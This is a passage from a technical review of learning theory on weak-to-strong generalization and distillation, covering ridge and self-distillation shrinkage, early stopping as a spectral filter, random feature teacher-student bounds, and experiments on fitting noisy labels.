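A student may beat its teacher at one sample size without improving any faster as data accumulate. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this rate of improvement. The teacher and student are both random feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and a ridge penalty applies to the trained output weights. The teacher learns from n noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's labels on fresh inputs.

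They assume that the variance of the k-th direction falls as k^(−α) and the truth's squared coefficient as k^(−1−2αr). A larger r means that more of the truth lies in strong directions. Under a power law like this, the ridge filter acts roughly as a cut-off: the model fits the K strongest directions and ignores the rest, and a smaller penalty means a larger K. If both models have plenty of features and r is at most 1, then, leaving out constants,

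teacher's excess error ≈ K/n + K^(−2αr).

The first term is the noise the teacher fits, and the second is the signal it misses. With α = 2 and r = ½, the second term is K^(−2). The sum is then smallest when K is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3).

Suppose n is a million. The best teacher fits about 100 directions and has an error of order 0.0001. An under-penalised teacher that fits 10,000 directions has an error of about 0.01, nearly all of it noise. Its student can reach an error of order 0.0001 by using a larger penalty and fitting only the 100 strongest directions, if it has at least about 10,000 teacher labels. As n grows, if the teacher fits n^(2/3) directions, its error falls only as n^(−1/3), while the student's falls as n^(−2/3).

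The contrast between teacher and student is greatest when the teacher has almost no penalty and so fits about n directions. The teacher's error then settles at a constant, as in tempered overfitting, but the student's error can still fall at the best possible rate.

The student cannot improve on the teacher's rate if the teacher already has the best penalty and enough features. Wu and colleagues prove that the best achievable rate is the same for both. For r up to 1, it is also the fastest rate that any method can guarantee from n noisy labels of this kind. This limit applies to the student too, because all its information about the truth comes from those labels through the teacher. The student's error could still be lower by a constant factor.

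Besides noise, a student can reduce the error that arises when the teacher has too few random features, which distorts the teacher's predictions even when its training labels are perfect. A student with more features can then have an error that falls faster than the teacher's, but only if r is above ½ and many other conditions hold. In both situations, the student this theory calls "strong" must fit fewer directions than the teacher does.

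Simulations showed all three outcomes. When the teacher was noisy and its penalty too small, its error stayed flat while a well-tuned student's error fell at the best rate. When the labels were noise-free and the teacher had too few features, two of three students improved on the teacher's rate. No student improved on the rate of an optimally penalised teacher. The formula for the student's error also tracked the results of experiments on handwritten digits, but Wu and colleagues apply it in some cases that the proof of its accuracy does not yet cover.

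### Without a penalty, the rate stays the same

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, had earlier reached a negative result for students with no penalty. The student is the minimum-norm fit with more features than labels. The teacher can be any set of linear weights, even one designed with knowledge of the truth.

A student can learn better from such a teacher than from true labels. Like the email student with a million weak features, this student behaves as if it had a hidden ridge penalty τ. On average it keeps a share s/(s + τ) of a direction with strength s, and τ takes the value that makes these shares add up to the number of labels. The student therefore underfits the strong directions a little and treats the signal in weak directions partly as noise. The best teacher compensates by scaling the truth up along strong directions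 and down along weak ones. Dropping the weakest features from the truth also helps.

Under power-law assumptions, even the best teacher does not change how fast the student's error falls. The value of τ depends only on the inputs and the number of labels.

The two results do not conflict, because Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with the same student trained on true labels, whereas Wu and colleagues compare it with its teacher. The condition that Wu and colleagues derive for a noisy teacher also agrees with Ildiz and colleagues' result. It requires the student to fit far fewer directions than it has labels. A minimum-norm student with ample features fits about as many directions as it has labels, so meeting the condition requires either a penalty or a limited number of features.

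### Self-distillation as repeated shrinkage

In self-distillation, the student often trains on the same inputs as its teacher and with the same penalty. The teacher has already multiplied the original labels' component in each direction by s/(s + λ), and the student multiplies it by the same fraction again. After k rounds, the component has been multiplied by (s/(s + λ))^(k+1). Mobahi and colleagues (2020) established the general form of this result, and *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) summarises it as an amplification of regularisation.

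Shrinking twice differs slightly from using one larger penalty. The last column of the table uses the single penalty that matches the student at s = 0.1.

| Variance s | Teacher, λ = 0.1 | Student, λ = 0.1 again | One model, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.8% | 3% |

In the second round, the student keeps more of the strong direction and less of the weak one, which makes the cut-off sharper. But too many rounds would shrink everything towards zero.

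Fitting a student to the teacher's scores with a second ridge penalty can undo memorisation. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails with 2,000 randomly flipped labels, written as +1 and −1, the emails whose correct answer is yes have an average label of 0.6. Suppose the teacher learns this shared average almost in full, and the ridge filter keeps half of each email's private deviation from it. A flipped email deviates by −1.6, so the teacher scores it 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and gets it wrong. The student trains on these scores, whose average is still 0.6, and halves the deviation again. It therefore scores the flipped email 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and gets it right. The score for correctly labelled emails drops from 0.8 to 0.7, so the student is less confident about them but still correct.

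Das and Sanghavi prove a similar result for cross-entropy. If 40% of labels are flipped, then with a suitable penalty the teacher is 60% accurate, while a student trained only on the teacher's soft labels is 100% accurate. With fewer flips the teacher is already perfect, and with more the student fails too. The proof makes the strong assumptions that any two training examples of the same class are equally similar, that examples of different classes have zero similarity, and that the training set can be treated as the whole population.

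This works only because random flips are private to each email. Both rounds of shrinkage would leave the refund rule almost untouched.

### How much weight to give the teacher

A self-distilled student can also train on a mixture, with weight ξ on the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ on the original noisy labels. At ξ = 0 it reproduces the teacher. If f = s/(s + λ), the student keeps a share f × (1 − ξ(1 − f)) of each direction in the original labels. A larger ξ therefore shrinks each direction more, so the student fits less of the noise but also less of the signal.

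Das and Sanghavi derive the best ξ for linear regression and prove that it rises with the noise. Their formula becomes simple if every direction has f = ½ and the truth is equally strong in each. The unit of noise here is the amount for which the penalty is already ideal.

| Noise variance | Best weight on the teacher's predictions | Weight on the original labels | Share of each direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
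| 0 | −2 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 10% |
| Very large | 2 | −1 | 0% |

When the noise is high, the best weight on the teacher, ξ, exceeds 1 and the original labels get a negative weight, which Das and Sanghavi call "anti-learning". In this example it only corrects a penalty λ that was too small for the noise, and a better choice of λ would do equally well. If the directions differ, self-distillation with the best λ and ξ can beat ridge regression with the best λ, for instance when the truth is strongest in the directions of greatest variance. In other cases self-distillation brings no improvement.

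The experiments used a final layer trained on fixed features from pretrained image networks. With 30% or 50% of labels wrong, weights above 1 on the teacher's predictions worked better than weights up to 1 on several datasets. Using the teacher's predictions alone did not help when the labels were clean, but it helped more as the share of wrong labels rose. Some runs confined the wrong labels to similar or easily confused classes, but the images that received them were still chosen at random. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a teacher that follows a consistent rule.

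A student trained only on the teacher's predictions keeps a fraction f² of each direction where the teacher keeps f. The difference, f² − f, equals λ times the derivative of f with respect to λ, so adding some of it to the teacher is approximately the same as changing the teacher's penalty. The best weight on the difference is therefore positive when the teacher's penalty is too small and negative when it is too large. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, use this kind of structure to prove, under almost no assumptions about the data, that the best mixture of teacher and student is strictly better than the teacher at every λ where the teacher's error is changing with λ.

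No ridge student beats an over-penalised teacher, but a weighted sum of their predictions can if the student's predictions get a negative weight. In the equal-variance example, a teacher with a penalty of 2 instead of the ideal 0.5 has an excess error of 0.56. A student with λ = 1 and unlimited teacher labels halves the teacher's weights, which are already too small, and so increases the error. But adding −1.76 times the student's predictions to 2.76 times the teacher's multiplies the teacher's weights by 1.88 and reduces the error to 0.44.

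In this simple case one could rescale the teacher directly. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) prove that mixing the teacher's and student's predictions helps for almost every pair of penalties, even when the student's inputs come from a different distribution. They also prove that teacher predictions and unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine the right mixing weight, so a small set of true labels is needed.

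### Weight decay in deep networks

Most deep networks train with weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. When only a final linear layer trains, with squared loss and plain gradient descent, weight decay is exactly a ridge penalty and the filter applies. Stopping training early has a similar effect, and a shorter training time corresponds to a larger λ.

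When all the layers train, weight decay still favours small weights, but the formula s/(s + λ) no longer holds because it assumes fixed directions and variances, and a deep network changes its features as it learns. The sum of squared weights is also a poor measure of what the network computes. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, multiplying the weights going into a unit by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 changes the penalty but not the predictions. If a normalisation layer rescales the outputs of the layer before it, shrinking the earlier layer's weights may not change any prediction.

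Even adding a second linear layer changes the result. Let the student's weight in one direction be a product of two trained weights, b = a₁a₂, with a penalty of λ(a₁² + a₂²). For a given b, this penalty is smallest when a₁ and a₂ have equal magnitude, where it equals 2λ|b| instead of ridge's λb². Minimising s(t − b)² + 2λ|b| for a positive t gives b = t − λ/s, or zero if that is negative. The student's weight is now the teacher's weight minus a fixed amount, rather than a fixed share of it. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, a teacher weight of 1 becomes 0.9 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0, where ridge would give 0.91 and 0.045. The penalty therefore removes small teacher weights completely, whether they are mistaken or correct.

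In fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls a pretrained student's weights towards zero, which weakens what it learned in pretraining as well as what the teacher's labels add. Penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights instead is closer to the linear theory, in which the student has no earlier learning for the penalty to remove.

The memorisation experiments also gave mixed results. Weight decay limited memorisation in some networks but not in others. A penalty too weak to prevent memorisation can still change which of the many exact fits the network reaches.

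## How can early stopping leave out the teacher's mistakes?

A student trained by gradient descent learns the strong directions in its data first and the weak ones much later. If the truth lies in strong directions and the teacher's mistakes lie in weak ones, then partway through training the student has learned nearly all of the truth and very little of the mistakes.

### How fast the student learns each direction

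Take the same linear student and teacher as for the ridge filter. Along a direction with variance s, call the teacher's weight a and the student's b. The average squared disagreement is s(a − b)², and its slope in b is −2s(a − b). Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves b steadily down this slope. If t is the training time, in units that absorb the factor of 2, then

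db/dt = s(a − b).

The gap between student and teacher shrinks at the rate s. Starting from b = 0, the student's weight is

b = a × (1 − e^(−st)).

The gradient-flow filter, 1 − e^(−st), is the fraction of the teacher's weight that the student has learned by time t along a direction with variance s. When the variance is 1, the student has learned 63% at t = 1 and 99% at t = 5. When the variance is 0.01, reaching the same fractions takes 100 times as long. With unlimited time, every fraction approaches 100% and the student comes to match the teacher.

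Suppose the truth contributes 1 to the variance of the labels, and the teacher's mistake adds a squared error of 0.1 in a separate direction. If the student has learned a fraction *a* of the truth and a fraction *b* of the mistake, its squared error is (1 − *a*)² + 0.1*b*².

| Truth lies where | Mistake lies where | Error at t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 50 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | s = 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
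| s = 1 | s = 1 | 0.175 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| s = 0.01 | s = 1 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.100 |

In the first row, a student that stops at t = 5 has less than a three-hundredth of the teacher's error, but by t = 1,000 its error has risen back to the teacher's level. In the second row, the filter acts equally on the truth and the mistake, so stopping early can only shrink both. The best stop, at about t = 2.4, lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.091. The refund rule is an example of this. In the third row, the student learns the mistake first, so stopping early only keeps it from learning the truth.

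### Early stopping compared with a ridge penalty

Stopping at time t has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty of λ = 1/t, which gives the ridge filter st/(1 + st). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani matched the two methods in this way in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2019).

| s × t | Share learned by time t | Share kept by ridge at λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
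| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

Early stopping and the matching ridge penalty treat weak directions almost the same way, but early stopping fits strong directions far more completely. It always leaves less of the truth unfitted, because e^(−st) is never larger than 1/(1 + st). It also fits more of the teacher's mistake, by a factor of at most 1.3. If the mistake is unrelated to the truth, the stopped student's squared error is therefore at most about 1.69 times the ridge student's, whatever the stopping time.

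That comparison ties λ to t. If we instead choose the best value of each, either method can have the lower error. In the first row of the earlier table, the best penalty is about 0.05, which keeps 95% of the truth and 16% of the mistake. The resulting error of 0.005 is about 18 times the error at the best stopping time. Ridge cannot remove the mistake without also noticeably shrinking the truth.

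The ridge penalty does better than early stopping when the teacher's errors grow gradually as the variance along each direction falls. Noise in a least-squares fit has this pattern because it is inversely proportional to the variance. Suppose the true weight is 1 along two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, and the teacher's squared errors in those weights are 0.1 and 1. The ideal student keeps 91% of the first weight and 50% of the second. Ridge gives both percentages at λ = 0.1, but no stopping time does. The error is 0.141 with the best penalty and 0.150 with the best stopping time, a much smaller difference than in the other example.

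### Why a small teacher's mistakes can lie in weak directions

Early stopping can leave out the teacher's mistakes only if they lie in weak directions, and a teacher can make such mistakes just because it is small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher and a student that are both random feature models. The teacher has few random features and trains on unlimited true labels, so its errors come only from its small size. The student has infinitely many features, starts from zero and trains on unlimited teacher labels by gradient flow.

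The simplest case is a linear network. Suppose the correct output equals one strong input with variance 1, and there are also a million weak, irrelevant inputs with variance 0.0001 each. The teacher has 10,000 features, each a random mixture of all the inputs, so it cannot isolate the strong input. The features span about a hundredth of the million dimensions. As a result, when the teacher gives the strong input a weight of 1, it also gives the weak inputs weights whose squares sum to about 100. This adds 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the squared error.

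With a weight of c on the strong input, the teacher's error is (1 − c)² + 0.01c², which is smallest at c = 0.990. At that weight the total error is 0.0099, of which about 0.0098 comes from the weak inputs and only 0.0001 from the slightly low weight on the strong one.

The student has enough features to treat each input separately. By t = 10 it has learned 99.995% of the teacher's weight on the strong input and 0.1% of the weights on the weak ones. Its error is then about 0.0001, a hundredth of the teacher's. By t = 100,000 it has learned the weights on the weak inputs too, and its error has risen to 0.0099, almost as high as the teacher's.

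These mistakes are systematic, not random. Early stopping removes them because the student is slow to learn them.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, in this linear model, a student stopped at the right time has an error at most proportional to the square of the teacher's error, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations, the fitted exponent relating the two errors was very close to 2.

A proof for networks with ReLU units shows that the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of teacher units. The proof requires a very large teacher, with on the order of 32⁴ (about a million) units for a quadratic target with 32 inputs. With a further assumption, the student's error is at most on the order of the teacher's error to the power 1.49. Simulations with a linear target, 32 inputs and only 16 to 256 teacher units showed a larger gain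 than this exponent implies. The gain disappeared when the student trained to convergence.

A further assumption is Gaussian universality, which means that replacing a network's features with Gaussian random numbers of the same variances leaves the expected error unchanged. The real features depend on one another in complicated ways because they are all functions of the same input. Researchers have checked universality numerically in several settings but have not proved it for these networks.

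### Why the gain stops at the square of the teacher's error

In the example, the student's error of 0.0001 is about the square of the teacher's 0.0099. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student of this kind can do much better. A slightly weaker version of the bound has a short proof.

Scale the problem so that the truth has an average square of 1, and call the teacher's squared error L. A teacher that minimises its squared error cannot improve by shrinking its predictions, and this implies that their average square is at most 1 − L. A student that starts from zero and trains on these predictions never produces larger ones on average. If we treat predictions as vectors, the truth has length 1 and the student's prediction has length at most √(1 − L). The distance between them is at least 1 − √(1 − L), so

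student's error ≥ (1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ L²/4.

The student can remove what the teacher added in other directions, but it cannot restore the part of the truth that the teacher's cautious predictions left out. The sharper bound has ¾ in place of ¼, and its exact form gives these values:

| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

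The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for any stopping time. It also covers ridge penalties and other convex penalties that are smallest at zero. A chain of students, each trained on the one before, still cannot get below L²/4.

The bound does not cover a student whose training starts from a useful prediction, or whose penalty pulls it towards one. Fine-tuning usually starts from pretrained weights, so the bound may not apply to a fine-tuned language model. It also does not directly limit accuracy. Wu and Sahai's student can answer nearly every question correctly after learning from a teacher whose accuracy is close to chance, because accuracy depends on the sign of the output, and a very small output can still have the right sign.

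### Which stopping times work

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses the same set-up and derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. It splits the error into bias and variance, which are defined over many students, each trained on a teacher with freshly drawn random features. The bias is the squared error of the average student, and the variance is how far individual students spread around that average.

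During training, the bias falls as the student learns the truth, and the variance rises as it learns mistakes that depend on the particular features its teacher drew. In the linear example, the bias falls from 1 to about 0.0001, while the variance rises from 0 to about 0.0098. In the limit of infinite training time, they add up to the teacher's error. Stopping early helps if the bias gets close to its minimum before the variance has grown much.

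The formulas allow a wide range of stopping times. Inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, where any function is a sum of spherical harmonics. These are waves that oscillate faster as their degree rises. Linear functions have degree 1, and a quadratic target can be a pure harmonic of degree 2. Ignoring constants, a ReLU student takes time d^(k+1) to learn harmonics of degree k. With d = 100, learning degree 4 takes about 10,000 times as long as learning degree 2.

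A teacher with d^α units can represent harmonics of degree below α. Suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ units, so the teacher's error is of order d⁻³. ReLU networks have no harmonics of degree 3 or 5, so the possible stops are as follows.

| Highest degree learned at the stop | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ |
| 6 | d⁻³, as for the teacher |

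It is best to stop just after the student has learned degree 2, when its error is the square of the teacher's. Stopping much later still gives a large improvement over the teacher, as long as the student has not reached the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity, where most of the teacher's mistakes lie. Stopping too soon is much worse, because the student has not learned the target function at all.

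Targets that mix several degrees are harder because their parts can need different stopping times, and the student has only one. Suppose the target also has a small part of degree 4, with a squared size of order d⁻⁵. The teacher can represent both parts, and each by itself would allow the full quadratic gain. But a student that stops after degree 2 misses the small part, and one that continues to degree 4 also learns the teacher's degree-4 mistakes about the large part. Either way, the error is of order d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶.

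Early stopping helps less when part of the target lies beyond the teacher's capacity. For example, if the target has a quadratic part and a degree-4 part of size 1/d, a teacher with d³ units learns the quadratic part well but hardly learns the degree-4 part, so its error is of order 1/d. Every student's error is also of order 1/d, because the labels contain almost no information about the degree-4 part, and stopping early can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. If the teacher can represent every part of the target, then for any mixture of those parts, some range of stopping times improves the order of the error.

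These results again assume universality. Oliveira and Paquette prove theorems about the formulas and assume that the errors of actual ReLU networks approach the formulas as d grows. Simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely. According to the paper's statement on AI use, language models helped produce the mixed-target examples and the last three appendices, so the mixed cases in particular would benefit from independent checking.

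### Networks that train their hidden layer

Random feature models keep their first layer fixed, but *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) analyses a network whose single hidden layer is trained. The inputs fall into tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same correct label, and at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong.

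After a small number of steps, a wide enough network gives the correct answer on every input in the clusters, including training examples with wrong labels, provided that the fraction of wrong labels in each cluster, ρ, is at most δ/8. Here δ is the gap between the numbers that stand for neighbouring classes on a scale from −1 to 1. With two classes the gap is 2, so up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is only 2.8%. The number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of clusters, apart from factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are.

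The explanation resembles the linear one. A correction shared by a whole cluster changes many outputs together and lies in a strong direction. Fitting one wrong label inside a cluster means separating that example from close neighbours, which lies in a weak direction. Li and colleagues prove that if two inputs are ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the network must move its weights at least about δ/ε from their starting values to fit both. The weights must therefore move further when a mislabelled example is closer to its neighbours. This also suggests penalising distance from the initial weights as an alternative to early stopping.

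The wrong labels need not be random for this theorem to apply, but they must be a small minority in every cluster. If thank-you emails form a cluster and the refund rule mislabels all of them, ρ is 1 in that cluster and the guarantee no longer applies. The network would learn the wrong answer for that cluster as quickly as it learns the right answers for the others.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Li and colleagues replaced labels at random and trained a network with 4.8 million parameters. Even when they corrupted half the labels, the network gave the true label for close to 100% of the training digits if training stopped early. After 200 passes over the data, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and its test accuracy had dropped. The effect was weaker on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

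In this theory, the hidden layer trains, but its weights stay close to their starting values while the network learns the correct labels, so the network's features hardly change. We can therefore infer little from the proof about a network that learns substantially new features.

### When the student learns features its teacher cannot use

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that does learn new features. Each input in the paper's artificial data has three patches. Two contain signals that indicate the class, and the third contains noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can appear with either sign, so a linear model cannot use it, but a network with ReLU units can.

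The teacher is a linear model. It does well on inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal, but it is right only half the time on inputs with only hard signals, because its answers there depend on things unrelated to the class. The student, a two-layer ReLU network, trains on the teacher's yes-or-no labels. With enough inputs that contain both signals, the student can learn how the hard signals relate to the class and apply that to inputs with only hard signals.

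How the student gets there depends on the amount of data. A signal recurs in many examples, while each noise patch occurs only once, so more data favour learning signals over memorising noise. Oh and colleagues distinguish two regimes:

- With scarce data, the student fits all the teacher's labels by memorising noise patches. If it has also learned the hard signals, the overfitting is benign and the student is nearly perfect on new inputs. With too few examples, the overfitting is harmful. The analysis gives the boundary between the two outcomes.
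- With abundant data, the student reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of the teacher's labels. In experiments, training on until it fitted every label brought its test error back to near the teacher's.

The harm from continuing to train in the second regime has been observed but not proved. It agrees with Wu and Sahai's expectation that a student will begin to imitate its teacher once it has more labels than it can fit without harm. In this model, early stopping matters most when teacher labels are plentiful.

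### A teacher that has itself stopped early

A teacher's stopping time also affects its soft labels. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* that a large network that has fully fitted its hard labels gives the labelled class a probability of nearly 1 and every other class nearly 0, so its soft labels carry almost no information beyond the hard ones. A teacher that stopped earlier still gives some probability to similar classes, and less to labels that do not fit the general pattern.

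Researchers trained a large image network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and used it to teach a five-layer student after 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 passes over the data. The teacher did not overfit during the 200 passes, but the student did best with the teacher from pass 80. This shows that the best model is not always the best teacher, but the experiment covered only one pair of networks and five stopping points, so it does not give a general rule for when to stop.

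Dong and colleagues also propose a way to get the benefit of early stopping while training to the end. They train the network on a mixture of the given label and the network's own current prediction, giving the prediction more weight as it becomes more accurate. In their theory, if fewer than half the labels in each cluster are wrong, the network's outputs converge to the correct labels, so early stopping is unnecessary.

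With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the method reached 90.8% accuracy on test images, against 87.6% for the best competing method in the paper's comparison. With 80% randomised, the figures were 73.9% and 67.9%. But the method also led by 2.4 points when the labels were clean, so part of its advantage may come from the network or the training schedule. The noise was spread evenly over the classes. Like the early-learning penalty of Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, the method would preserve any systematic error that the network had learned early.

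### Why students do not match their teachers even on training data

Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match their teacher's probabilities, even when the two share an architecture, but measured the disagreement only on average. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) looked at individual examples and found that the deviations follow a pattern.

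For each example, they took the class to which the teacher gave the highest probability and compared the two models' probabilities for it. Students tended to exaggerate how high or low the teacher's confidence was. In image tasks, when the teacher's probability was low, the student's was usually even lower. This happened on test images in all 18 settings, though only faintly in some, and on training images in 13. In most language tasks, the student's probability was instead even higher when the teacher's was very high. Four language settings in which teacher and student differed in size showed no clear pattern.

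Nagarajan and colleagues explain this with the gradient-flow filter. Suppose the teacher trains on the original labels until time T, and the student then trains on the teacher's outputs for the same inputs until time t. Along a direction with variance s, the student has learned a share of the original labels equal to

(1 − e^(−sT)) × (1 − e^(−st)).

As with repeated ridge shrinkage, the second round mainly affects weak directions. For example, take T = t = 3:

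| Variance s | Teacher | Student | One model that matches the student at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 7% | 21% |

Stopping the teacher sooner would not give the same result as training a student, as the last column shows. A single model that has learned 90% of the strong direction has learned 21% of the weak one, three times as much as the student. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever the student and a single model have learned the same share of one direction, the student has learned less of any weaker one. Mobahi and colleagues had argued that distillation and early stopping work in opposite ways, but they studied ridge-like penalties without gradient descent. Under gradient descent, distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping.

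The proof covers linear regression, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Nagarajan and colleagues tracked how the first-layer weights of a small network grew along different directions in images of digits. The teacher's weights reached their final size sooner along the stronger directions, and this tendency was more pronounced in the student. A convolutional network gave similar results.

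To connect this with confidence, they changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 at random. Fitting such labels depends mostly on weak directions, so the teacher should be less confident on the mislabelled images and the student less confident still. As expected, the teacher's confidence was low on those images, even though it had fitted 99.9% of its training labels, and the student's was lower. A student with the same architecture reached 72.7% accuracy on test images, against the teacher's 69.8%. A smaller student reached 69.2%, compared with 64.9% when it trained directly on the noisy labels.

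When a teacher has memorised a wrong label, its soft label may still give some probability to other answers, and training a student on that soft label amplifies this uncertainty. The wrong labels here were random and came from the teacher's own training data. But a teacher that follows the refund rule would be confident in its wrong answers, so a student that exaggerates the teacher's confidence would not correct them.

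Stronger filtering also hurts when the teacher has learned too little. In a controlled test, Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher to fit all of CIFAR-100 and another to fit only half of it. Students of the fully fitted teacher were more accurate than their teacher, while students of the half-fitted teacher did worse than they would have without distillation. Switching to the original labels partway through training helped the students of the half-fitted teacher and hurt the others. Several student language models were also slightly less accurate than their teachers. In recognising duplicate questions, accuracy fell from 83.5% for the teacher to 82.5% for the student with a small model, and from 89.7% to 89.0% with a medium one. Their teachers had fitted only 85.0% and 92.3% of the training labels. If such a teacher has not yet fully learned a useful direction, the second round of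 filtering removes still more of it, much as a ridge student cannot improve on a teacher whose penalty was already too large.

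## Is it ever better to train until every label is fitted?

Benign overfitting concerns whether a fully trained student predicts well. This is easily confused with whether the same student predicted better earlier in training. A student whose error falls to 2% and then rises to 3% as it fits the last wrong labels predicts well, but its training should have stopped sooner. If the error instead falls steadily to 30%, there is no reason to stop training early, even though the student predicts badly.

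In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report image experiments in which large, deep networks gain almost nothing from stopping early. They also analyse a simpler model and prove that training it to the end is best.

### Cats, dogs and automobiles

The training set has 7,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs have correct labels. The other 1,400 are automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová track two errors during training. The memorisation error is the share of these automobiles for which the network's answer differs from the random label. It starts near 50% and reaches zero once the network has fitted all the random labels. The test error is the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassifies.

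The experiments compared a network with fixed random features, convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks, which have shortcut connections around some of their layers. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per example. The trainable networks ran for 1,500 passes over the data with squared loss and no weight decay. Each curve averages about 30 runs on the same dataset.

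In the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the network fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their best test error only after the memorisation error had reached zero, and their test error hardly changed afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore propose that large, deep image classifiers with good test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random.

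"Fitted" here means that the network predicts the labelled class. After 1,500 passes the squared loss was still above zero and falling slowly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at an exact fit.

Using automobiles also makes the task easier, because none appear in the test set. A network that learns to recognise them can give them any label without lowering its test accuracy. Random label flips would put the errors among the cats and dogs themselves.

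### Does the result depend on the set-up?

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this by giving the random labels to 1,400 extra images of cats and dogs instead. About half of those labels are correct by chance, so roughly 10% of all the labels are wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again had their lowest average test error after fitting every random label. After that point, their test error rose less than in the shallow and fixed-feature networks, but with squared loss some of the deeper networks still got visibly worse.

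Other controls changed the training method. One used cross-entropy, randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a decaying learning rate, which is closer to normal practice for image classifiers. Five networks, each with about 2.7 million parameters, were trained on 6,144 images, and most of the networks were trained for 2,000 passes. Test error levelled off and stayed near its lowest value, whether the random labels were on automobiles or on cats and dogs. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or batch size affected how much test error rose late in training, but the rise remained smaller in the large, deep networks.

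Finally, they varied the data for one residual network, using between 1,536 and 9,216 images with random labels on up to 80% of them. In every condition, the network fitted all the random labels and test error ended close to its lowest recorded value. That lowest value varied widely, partly because more random labels left fewer correct ones to learn from. These runs used images of automobiles, so they do not show that a network can fit very noisy labels on cats and dogs without harm.

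### A kernel with a built-in penalty

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study when the end of training can be the best point to stop, using kernel regression trained by gradient flow without a ridge penalty. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the number of labels grows in proportion to d. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, under which the label is yes when a weighted sum of the input's numbers is positive. The rest are random.

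In this limit, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. The shared part is linear in the inputs and learns the rule. The individual part connects each training example only to itself, so it can fit any label but adds nothing to the prediction on a new input. The ratio b is the strength of the individual part divided by that of the shared part.

At the end of training the student fits every label exactly. Along a direction of strength s in the training inputs, the shared part has then learned a fraction

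s / (s + b).

This is the ridge filter with b in place of λ. The email student with a million weak features had a built-in penalty of the same kind. The student should stop early only if this penalty is too weak.

The right strength follows from how noisy the labels are. With labels written as +1 and −1, a linear prediction can account for at most a share a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)² of their variance. The rest acts as noise, and the best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal:

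b* = (1 − a²)/a² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If 20% of the labels are random, a² is 0.41 and b* is 1.45. The table applies the theory's formulas to this case, with as many labels as input dimensions and a student that starts from zero.

| Built-in penalty b | Lowest test error during training | Test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (too weak) | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| 1.45 (b*) | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 10 (too strong) | 31.5% | 31.5% |

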